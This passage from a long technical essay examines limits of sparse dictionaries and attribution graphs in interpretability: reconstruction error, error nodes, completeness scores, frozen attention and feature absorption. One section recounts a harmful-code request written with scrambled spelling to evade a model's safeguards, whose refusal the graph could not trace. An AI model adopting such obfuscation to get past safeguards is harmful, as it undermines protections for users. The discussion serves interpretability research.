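No formula converts either of the first two measures into the third, because later layers may depend little on a large part of an activation and heavily on a small part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a relevant experiment by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. They took vectors that represented particular concepts and split each one into a small part, built from directions that strongly affect which words the model will produce, and a remainder. The small part typically held 6 to 7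 percent of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the same part of another concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. The experiment did not test what an SAE would have missed, and the survey found no replication. But it suggests that an error of 7 percent could change the model's output very little or a great deal, depending on which part of the activation is missing.

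Unexplained variance can also mislead when a single direction dominates. Many language models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, that stay much the same whatever the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction in the middle layers of the models they studied. An SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, which hides how it does on everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then

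unexplained variance outside the direction ≈ reported unexplained variance / (1 − w)

The SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04 percent of the total variance unexplained, but they left 33 percent unexplained outside the dominant direction. Some released dictionaries have the same problem to a lesser degree. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the reported share. For the first Gemma Scope, the two were nearly equal.

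A low reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary has found the right features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAE training runs on artificial data with 256 known features packed into 64 dimensions. No run recovered the features by the definition set in advance, and the paper concludes that an SAE can reconstruct its input almost perfectly without finding any of them.

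### How large the error is

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported errors for CLTs of several sizes. Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but even the largest still had substantial errors. In 2026, Draye, Palit and colleagues presented *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training CLTs, and gave figures for two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows these results alongside two for SAEs.

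| Model | Dictionary | Measure | Share missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer research model | CLT, 10 million features, 88 active per token | Normalized error | About 11.5% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT, 30 million features, 235 active per token | Normalized error | 21.7% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLTs | Unexplained variance | About 20–30% | Draye and colleagues |
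| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | SAEs of three sizes | Unexplained variance | At most 35% | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middle layer | SAEs, 64 features active per token | Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction | 33% | Delisle and Tan |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the measures differ and because CLTs rebuild MLP outputs while these SAEs rebuild the residual stream. In the first two rows, however, the error is nearly twice as large for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in Anthropic's case studies, as for the small research model, even though Haiku's dictionary is three times the size and has more than twice as many features active per token. If the percentages compare squared lengths, as is usual, the error for Haiku is nearly half as long as the MLP output.

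Errors of this size change what a model predicts. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because each layer receives activations distorted by the replaced layers before it, and the CLT was not trained on such activations.

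### Why the local replacement model matches exactly

A replacement model that so often gives a different answer is a poor guide to the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore corrected it separately for each prompt they studied, which produces the local replacement model. The construction has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, the output of every MLP layer at every token, and the normalization denominators, which are the numbers the model divides activations by to keep their scale steady.
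2. Use the CLT to approximate each MLP output, starting from the original model's activations.
3. Subtract each approximation from the true output. This leaves one error vector per layer and token.
4. Run the model again with the CLT in place of the MLP layers. Hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values, and add each error vector back where it arose.

Other teams have adopted the method for ordinary transcoders, which each cover a single layer. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes replacing each MLP with its transcoder plus "an input-specific error term" and freezing the attention patterns and denominators in the same way.

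The output has to match because, at every layer, the approximation plus the error is the true value:

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

If an MLP's true output is (3, 4) and the CLT produces (3, 3), the error vector is (0, 1), and adding it to the CLT's output gives (3, 4). The next layer then receives the same input as in the original model. Repeating this correction at every layer leaves the final prediction unchanged.

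This correction guarantees an exact match for any dictionary, even one that has learned nothing. If the CLT had produced (0, 0), the error vector would have been (3, 4), and the sum would still have been (3, 4). An exact match is therefore not evidence that anyone understands the model. Shi and colleagues point out that the agreement includes computation that the method assigned to the errors rather than to features.

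The correction is also valid for only one prompt. Suppose on a different prompt the MLP's true output is (1, 2) and the CLT produces (1, 1.8). The right correction is then (0, 0.2). Adding the earlier correction would give (1, 2.8), which is further from the true output than the uncorrected result. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the local replacement model as identical to the original "but only on the given input".

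Ameisen and colleagues compared the match between the two models to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They wrote that the models may still use different mechanisms, and they did not present the match as proof of understanding. The correction is needed to make the arrows into a feature add up to the input that the feature receives in the original model.

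### What an error node looks like

In an attribution graph, each error vector becomes an error node. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so a ten-token prompt can produce up to 170 error nodes before pruning. A feature node usually has a label in words and arrows from earlier nodes and to later ones, while an error node has only outgoing arrows and nobody can label it. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". The missing part did have causes in the original model, which computed it from the prompt, but the graph doesn't show them because the method treats each error as a constant.

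Even a small reconstruction error can supply all of a later feature's input. In the earlier example, where the vector (3, 4) is rebuilt as (3, 3), the normalized error is only 4 percent. A later feature that multiplies the entries by 0.5 and 1 and adds the results has a total input of 5.5, with 4.5 from the CLT's features and 1 from the error node. A feature that multiplies the entries by −1 and 1 instead has a total input of 1, all of it from the error node, because the rebuilt vector contributes −3 + 3 = 0. Someone tracing the second feature backwards would have to stop at the error node.

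Experiments on trained models confirm that errors can strongly affect performance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which removing the residual stream's error nodes from graphs built with SAEs severely disrupted the model's performance. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

### A refusal with no visible origin

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request for a harmful computer program, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safeguards. In the attribution graph, features related to refusal were active where the reply began. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

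They had more success with harmful requests in general, where they found features for specific kinds of harm feeding into a broader feature for harmful requests. This makes sense as part of a route to refusal. The scrambled request may have led to the refusal by the same route or a quite different one, and the graph cannot show which.

Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised by the failure, because the scrambled prompt was unlike the text on which they had trained the CLT. This explanation is plausible, but it raises a concern for safety work, because people often write strange prompts on purpose to get past a model's safeguards. The CLT is therefore likely to do worst on some of the prompts that safety researchers most need to understand.

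### What the error might contain

The reconstruction error cannot all be noise. A microscope's camera adds random specks to a picture, but copying numbers out of a language model adds nothing comparable, so noise here would have to mean variation that the model does not use. Leaving out the error makes the model's predictions worse, so the model must use at least some of it. Some unused variation does exist. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Dan Braun and colleagues in which the direction of greatest variance at one place in a model had no effect on its behaviour after the first token. An ordinary dictionary still devoted 593 features to that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's outputs used two.

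Another possibility is that the error consists of concepts too rare for the dictionary to have learned. Ameisen and colleagues partly explained their own reconstruction errors this way. If so, a larger dictionary would recover more of what is missing.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) ran the standard early test of this idea in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. "Dark matter" is the field's name for whatever a dictionary fails to explain. They reasoned that if the error consists of directions the SAE has not learned yet, a linear formula, in which each output is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, should predict much of it. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, such formulas predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the error, depending on the SAE. They summarized this as about half.

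As the dictionaries grew, the predictable part of the error shrank, which fits the idea that larger dictionaries pick up missing concepts. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed roughly the same size as long as the number of active features did not change. New SAEs trained on this remainder reconstructed it less accurately than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and their features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing feature strengths hardly reduced the remainder. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens, so the errors were not random.

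Engels and colleagues also put each part of the error back into the model separately, and the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the part's size. The error therefore affects the model's behaviour, but this does not show that it contains concepts, because removing almost any part of an activation can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted relationship between the number of features n and the unexplained variance as

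unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

By this formula, an SAE with 16,000 features leaves about 31 percent unexplained, and one with a million leaves about 22 percent. The predicted figure never falls below 18.6 percent, however many features are added. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating it as a proven limit. They also note that "about half" is an average over the entries of the error vector, some of which vary much more than others, so it is not a share of the whole error.

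If there is such a floor, the most likely reason is structure that a sparse dictionary cannot express well. SAEs rely on the assumption that a model represents each concept as a single direction and uses few concepts at a time, but some representations do not fit this. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model that keeps a running count of characters represents the count as a position along a curve. A dictionary can only cover the curve with separate features for different stretches of it, much as short straight lines can approximate a circle. More features give a closer fit, so curvature alone does not prove that some error must always remain. A component that is active on nearly every token poses a different problem. Training penalizes active features, so the loss may be lower if the SAE leaves such a component in the error than if it represents it.

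Newer work has shown that part of the error comes from a fixable fault in training. Delisle and Tan found that on tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 active features on the dominant direction, leaving almost none for anything else. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error outside it fell by 34 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. It fell by only 1 to 5 percent for the other models they tested, and a substantial error remained in all of them.

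The evidence so far suggests that reconstruction error comes from a mixture of unlearned concepts, structure that fits the method poorly, and training faults. Nobody has established the proportions for any large model. These studies also did not examine Anthropic's CLTs, whose errors might have a different mix of causes.

### Whether the error is like blur

Reconstruction error in sparse dictionaries could be compared to a microscope's limited resolution, but a light microscope blurs according to a rule that its users know in advance. It merges objects closer together than about 200 nanometres, wherever they lie on the slide and whatever they do in the cell. A biologist therefore knows that the microscope will miss individual viruses but not whole nuclei, and can choose another instrument to study viruses.

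A microscope loses details below a certain size, but sparse dictionaries have no comparable rule for what they miss. Whether a dictionary captures something depends on how often it occurred in the training text and whether a few directions can express it, and neither has much to do with how important it is on a particular prompt. The missing part can be a trivial shade of meaning or all the steps from a request to a refusal. A blurred picture of a cell still shows that the cell has a nucleus, but the graph of the scrambled request does not show even roughly why the model refused.

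Attribution graphs are better than microscope slides at showing where something is missing. Only someone who knows how a slide was prepared can tell that the fat is missing, or that a Golgi stain has left out most of the neurons. In an attribution graph, error nodes show the layer and token of each failed reconstruction and how strongly it influenced later steps.

Error nodes mark only what the dictionary failed to rebuild. They do not show why attention patterns formed, since the method freezes those patterns, or whether features are labelled correctly. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Error nodes could not have revealed this mistake, because the dictionary had rebuilt the activations and the error was in the description.

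Error nodes are more like the dark patch that metal braces can leave in an MRI scan of the head than like blur. A radiologist can see that signal is missing and roughly where, but not what tissue is there. Braces affect the same area in every patient who wears them, so doctors can plan around the patch. But researchers who give a model an unusual prompt find out where the gaps are only after drawing the graph.

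## How much of a computation an attribution graph explains

Error nodes mark what a dictionary failed to reconstruct, so researchers can calculate how much of a prediction they can trace without reaching one. Published figures for how much attribution graphs explain range from "a small fraction" to about 90 percent. The range is wide because the figures are shares of different things: the prompts researchers tried, the predictions a replacement model matched, the influence on a single predicted token, or all the mechanisms in a model.

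### From a prompt to a diagram

To introduce their method, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer research model the name of an invented organization, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". It predicted the three letters as a single token, so the graph for that token should show how the model combined them.

The raw graph has a node for every active feature at every token of the prompt, which makes it far too dense to read. Even before it is simplified, it leaves out how attention patterns are formed, because the method holds them fixed. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" has almost no influence on the output in this graph because the word mainly affects where the model attends. The model also may not have needed the word much, since the prompt already supplied the N.

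A program then prunes the graph. It calculates how much each node influences the output along all paths, ranks the nodes, and keeps enough of the highest-ranked ones to account for about 80 percent of the total influence. It then does the same for the arrows between the remaining nodes, with a threshold of 98 percent. Typically, about one arrow in 500 remains. Ameisen and colleagues set the thresholds by hand to balance readability against lost paths, and they describe the choice as arbitrary.

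They showed how much completeness is lost at different pruning thresholds on a similar prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The completeness score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and anything pruned counts as unexplained.

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
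| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the score by 0.17, and cutting another 28 lowers it by a further 0.12, more than four times as much per node. A graph small enough to read at a glance therefore leaves out much of what the dictionary captured.

Even 55 nodes are a lot to follow, so researchers group them by hand. In the "Digital Analytics" graph, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to different capitalizations and contexts. Only the first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features influence the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them into one box, called a supernode. The finished diagram has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features for producing that word's first letter in the right position, and then to features for producing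 "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym that began with N.

Grouping features into one box hides the differences between them, and some features have little to do with the box's label. For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one feature that the researchers grouped under his name is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues also tried grouping features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

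The researchers deliberately did not score the finished diagrams. The diagrams often omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that register that a prompt is a maths problem, and a score would count those omissions as failures. That is reasonable for diagrams meant to highlight the interesting steps, but it means the diagrams most readers see have no measure of how much they explain.

### How the two scores work

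Ameisen and colleagues defined two scores for attribution graphs whose nodes have not yet been grouped. Both use the absolute values of the arrows' weights, rescaled so that the weights of the arrows into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows' rescaled weights, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all paths from that node to the output.

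The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score looks at one node at a time. It takes the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most:

completeness = Σ w(v)·s(v) / Σ w(v)

Here s(v) is the share of node v's input that does not come from error nodes, and w(v) is the node's influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1.

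Suppose a graph contains one token, two features, A and B, and an output. The output takes 0.7 of its input from B and 0.3 from an error node. B takes 0.8 from A and 0.2 from another error node, and A takes all its input from the token. Only one path runs from the token to the output, so

replacement = 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The other 0.44 starts at error nodes: 0.3 reaches the output directly and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 reaches it through B. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1, B has a weight of 0.7, and A has a weight of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56:

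completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 1) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.56) = 1.82 / 2.26 ≈ 0.81

The same graph is therefore 56 percent or 81 percent explained, depending on the score.

The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens as chains get longer. If every node in a chain takes 80 percent of its input from the previous node and 20 percent from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8 however long the chain is. But the replacement score is multiplied by 0.8 at every arrow, so it falls to 0.64 after two arrows, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. The replacement score is more useful for tracing a prediction back to the prompt, and the completeness score is more useful for learning what typically feeds an important node.

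Both scores can overstate how much of a computation the graph explains. They count a feature as explained even if nobody knows what it does. They can also understate the importance of errors, because they use the absolute values of inputs. Suppose a feature receives +3 from one earlier feature, −3 from another and +1 from an error node. Its total input is 1, and without the error it would be 0. But in absolute values, the error node supplies only one seventh of the input, so the scores treat the other 86 percent as explained.

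### What the scores are for real graphs

The best-known scores, 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, are for a single graph that Ameisen and colleagues presented as a representative example. They made it using the 18-layer model and a CLT with 10 million features. The prompt was "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completed with "telephone".

For the same prompt, they also built a graph from single-layer transcoders. Its completeness score was almost the same, at 0.78, but its replacement score was only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain most of the difference. On another prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 arrows in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the graph from single-layer transcoders. If every node had the average share of its input explained, the replacement scores would be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. These estimates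 are rough, partly because they combine two prompts, but they are close to the real scores.

A CLT shortens chains because a single feature can write to many layers. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT merged them into features at the first layer. The CLT graph is easier to read, but it could not show Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, as the single-layer graph did. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that if the original model does the same, the CLT misrepresents how it works. A higher replacement score can therefore come from skipping steps that the model takes.

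In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained CLTs with about 1.2 million features for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base and compared four ways of deciding which features are active. JumpReLU, which Anthropic used, gives each feature its own threshold. Per-Layer TopK activates the ten strongest features in each of the 36 layers. Cross-Layer TopK, the new method, activates the 360 strongest across all layers, so layers that are hard to rebuild can have more active features. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares the total among many tokens during training and uses thresholds afterwards. They report scores averaged over 100 prompts.

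| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

The best average replacement score is close to the 0.61 from March 2025, but the models, prompts and dictionary sizes all differ, so this does not show that the method failed to improve over those 20 months. In the table, JumpReLU has the largest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. Adding features can therefore raise the score while making the graph harder to follow.

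Another measure is how often the replacement model picks the same top token as the original. For the 18-layer model, it did so on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" test because one mistake anywhere in the computation can spoil the result. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an independent attempt with the small model GPT-2, reports 59 percent. The local replacement model matches every time because researchers add the errors back, so the agreement rate depends on which replacement model is meant.

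A replacement model's predictions can move closer to the original model's without improving the attribution graph. In a joint replication of the method by five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the two models' predictions closer together. The gap, measured as KL divergence (which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical), fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The researchers thought a different training setup might avoid this.

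How much of a computation a graph explains also depends on the choice of test prompts. Zhuo and colleagues used a prompt only if the model predicted the right next token without being nearly certain, and the token was rare in ordinary text and had not already appeared in the prompt. These rules exclude trivial predictions, but they also exclude cases where the model copies a word from earlier in the text, which are among the cases attribution graphs explain least.

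### What fixed attention patterns hide

Ameisen and colleagues gave an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows strong arrows from features on the first "Sally" to the output. These arrows are correct, but they do not explain why the model copied that word rather than another.

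The likely reason is that "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time. Researchers had already found induction heads in much smaller models. These are attention heads that attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. (An attention head is one of several units in an attention layer, each with its own attention pattern.) Since older methods could explain this behaviour, Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their graph might be seen as a step backwards.

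Neither score would reveal the problem. A graph with a single arrow, from the token "Sally" to the output, would get a perfect 1 on both, because none of the influence starts at an error node. The scores measure how much of the influence researchers can trace once they know where the model attended, so leaving out why the model attended there doesn't lower them.

The same thing happened with a harder task, in which the researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three answers: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku correctly chose B, and the graph traced this choice to the letter B in the list of options and to a feature on the tokens after it. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, which is the main step to be explained. Ameisen and colleagues said they had found many cases in which treating attention patterns as fixed makes their graphs "essentially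 useless".

The attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" includes everything needed to identify which earlier word the model copied, but nothing that explains why it copied that word.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but a feature can also affect the output by staying inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer a question. When a question is about someone the model knows, features for known people suppress these "can't answer" features, and the model answers. To explain why the model sometimes invents an answer, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. A default graph does not show this because it omits features with a strength of zero, and the omission does not lower either score.

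Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. Finding such a feature is hard because the dictionary has tens of millions of features, and almost all of them are inactive on any given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and concentrating on features that were active for at least one of the two. This approach works when researchers have a good idea of what to compare, but it partly gives up one of the main attractions of attribution graphs, which is that researchers can use them to explore a model without a hypothesis.

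In their list of questions for future work, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues noted that an attribution graph explains what the model did on a prompt but leaves open why it did not do something else. Many safety questions are about what a model did not do, such as why it failed to refuse a dangerous request.

### Attempts to trace attention

Anthropic's researchers began to fill the larger gap within months. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention patterns by breaking down the numbers that produce them. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and tokens with higher scores supply more of the information that the head moves. The score depends on the activation q at the token that receives the information and the activation k at the token that might supply it:

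score = qᵀWk

W is a table of weights that belongs to the head. An SAE can rebuild q as a sum of directions u with strengths f, and k as a sum of directions v with strengths g. Multiplying out the formula then gives one term for each pair of features:

score = Σ fᵢgⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms with errors or fixed offsets

A large positive term means that a pair of features contributed strongly to the head's attention to that token. If 100 features are active at each of the two tokens, one head has 10,000 pairs, so the researchers rank the pairs by the size of their terms and look at the largest.

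With this method, Kamath and colleagues found two steps behind the "Aunt Sally" prediction. At the first "Sally", features for first names paired with features for titles on the word before it, so certain heads carried over the information that this was an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads gave high scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, and so attended to "Sally". When the researchers suppressed the features for aunt and uncle names in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

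They made less progress on the multiple-choice question. They found that certain heads attend to tokens with an active "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the text calls for a choice between options. This explains how the model gets from the right answer to the right letter. They then tried to find out why the "correct answer" feature was active on 1945. It seemed to draw on features for that year and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the connections between the question and the answer, so they could not explain how the model knew the date.

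The method also explains attention scores but not the attention pattern, which depends on how each token's score compares with the others. A standard head raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If "Sally" has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0, "Sally" receives 88 percent of the attention. If the other token has a score of 3, "Sally" receives only 27 percent, with its own score unchanged. A full explanation would therefore also cover why the other tokens scored low. Kamath and colleagues could check this case by case, but had no automatic way to find the tokens and features that mattered.

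Tracing attention between two transcoder features many layers apart is difficult because information can travel through an enormous number of sequences of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow spans only one layer. But the arrows through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and may describe the model's behaviour only on the exact prompt being traced.

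Another option is to replace the attention layers with trained features, as the CLT does for MLP layers. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which do this by combining the patterns of a layer's existing heads. When Kamath and colleagues experimented with them, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. Researchers thus had to either leave attention out or accept more errors.

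*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) split the space in which attention heads compute their scores into a few simple parts that people can interpret. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) is an interactive tool for studying what individual heads do across many texts. But a single head may not be the right unit to study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divided up a small language model's weights instead of its activations, and found that the parts of its attention layers typically spanned several heads.

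### Why a graph of influences is not an algorithm

Bushnaq and colleagues also made a more basic objection, which would apply even to an attribution graph that covered attention and had no error nodes. They argued that a full explanation of a model's behaviour should be an algorithm that someone could run, in the form of a computational graph that specifies every operation between the input and the output. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

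An attribution graph for one prompt can look the same for two rules that give different results on other inputs. For example, suppose a step in a model multiplies two numbers, x and y, which are 2 and 3 on a certain prompt, so the result is 6. A common way to measure an input's influence is to multiply its value by how fast the result changes with it. Raising x by 1 raises the result by 3, so the influence of x is 2 × 3 = 6. The influence of y is 3 × 2 = 6. The rule 3x + 2y − 6 gives the same result and the same influences on this prompt, so its graph would look the same. But if x and y both double, the first rule gives 24 and the second gives 18.

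This matters for attention, which multiplies the information a head moves by the attention pattern. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the difficulty by holding the pattern constant. Each feature's total input in the local replacement model is then the sum of its arrows, so their graphs are closer to an algorithm than this example suggests. But the fixed patterns and error corrections apply to only one prompt, so a new prompt needs a new graph.

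Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues called attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers have to compare graphs for many sums. Ameisen and colleagues had already written that the field's ultimate goal is an explanation that holds for every input, and that their own work falls short of it.

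The objection is to treating an attribution graph, which records one run of a model, as a full explanation of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to their own work, which also relies on such graphs, but they still considered the graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows through a model. A record of one run can be valuable without being an algorithm, much as a doctor can learn from an X-ray film of a patient swallowing without a theory of every muscle involved.

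### Why 0.6 and "a small fraction" can both be true

Lindsey and colleagues, who used the same method as Ameisen and colleagues, wrote that even their successful case studies capture only "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". This seems hard to reconcile with a replacement score of about 0.6.

The two figures are shares of different things. A replacement score is a share of the influence on one predicted token in one text, while the model's mechanisms include everything it can do with any text. Only 235 of the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT are active at a typical token, so a graph for a ten-token prompt can include at most about 2,350 different features, or fewer than one in 10,000. Even a graph with a perfect score would leave almost all of the CLT's features unexamined, along with anything in the model that the CLT missed.

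A score of 0.6 overstates what someone learns from a published diagram of a single prompt. The score doesn't account for why the model attends where it does or for the effects of inactive features. Pruning then removes some of what the graph captured, and grouping removes more. The scores are therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts.

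Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They relied on their own judgement and said the figure was hard to quantify precisely. Because it is a share of prompts, it can't be multiplied by a replacement score of 0.6 to conclude that the method explains 15 percent of a model. Researchers may learn nothing from a graph with a high score, like the one for "Aunt Sally", and may still find an important step in a graph with many error nodes.

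Failures are also often hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, they could not tell from the graphs whether the dictionary lacked a feature for the planned word or the model had not planned at all.

Covering a small fraction does not alone weaken the microscope comparison, since pathologists also draw conclusions about a whole liver from a small tissue sample. They can because they have compared many samples and know how much liver tissue varies from place to place. Interpretability researchers do not yet have similar knowledge of how much a model's mechanisms vary between prompts. Lindsey and colleagues called their case studies "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They suspected that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere in the model's behaviour,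 but said they could not guarantee it.

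## How a sparse dictionary imposes a decomposition

Premise 3 is true. Sparse dictionaries and the people who train them partly impose the units of the record. Developers who train two dictionaries on the same model get different features if they change the number of features, the number that can be active at once, or just the random starting values. Researchers still disagree about how many features would appear under every reasonable choice of these settings, and about whether the model itself uses those features.

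### Two dictionaries for coloured shapes

Suppose a model represents pictures of a single shape, which is either red or blue and either a triangle or a square. The model has one direction for each of these four properties. Every direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, and each activation is the sum of one colour and one shape:

activation for a red triangle = red + triangle

One dictionary for this model has the features red, blue, triangle and square, and another has red triangle, red square, blue triangle and blue square. The sum of two perpendicular unit vectors has length √2, so the red-triangle feature has the direction (red + triangle)/√2 and needs a strength of √2, about 1.41, to rebuild the activation.

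| | Dictionary of properties | Dictionary of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 4 | 4 |
| Features active for a red triangle | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so any preference between them comes entirely from the sparsity penalty. The loss for a basic SAE includes a penalty proportional to the total strength of the active features, which is lower for the dictionary of combinations. A penalty on the number of active features also favours the combinations. Training would therefore produce a dictionary with no feature for "red", even though this model has a direction for red by definition.

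*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with three colours and three shapes. Giving each colour and each shape its own feature takes six features, while giving each combination its own feature takes nine. A dictionary with only six features cannot have one for every combination, so size also affects the result. At the extreme, a dictionary with a separate feature for every activation in the training data would need only one active feature for each one, but it would explain nothing.

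### Splitting and absorption

When developers enlarge a dictionary, several narrow features often replace a broad one. For example, features for algebra and geometry might replace one for mathematics. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that one Gemma Scope SAE had separate features for words starting with uppercase and lowercase L. A split like this does little harm, because a researcher can easily find both features and combine them.

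Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", then searched the model's CLT for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true feature for saying "during" would be. They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the CLT grew. A smaller CLT might have broader features, but it would capture less of the model's computation. A box with a simple label in a finished attribution graph may therefore be several features that people grouped together.

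Narrow features can still reflect real differences. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two CLT features that both respond to the word "green", have similar top examples and promote similar words, but affect the model's behaviour differently. Merging them because they look alike would lose that difference.

Feature absorption is more misleading than splitting. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE could represent it with two active features, "starts with S" and "short". If their directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the total strength is 2. The SAE could instead build the starts-with-S direction into the "short" feature and leave the general feature inactive, for a total of 1.41. The arithmetic is the same as for the red triangle, but here the general feature stays in the dictionary and is active on most words that start with S, though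 not on "short".

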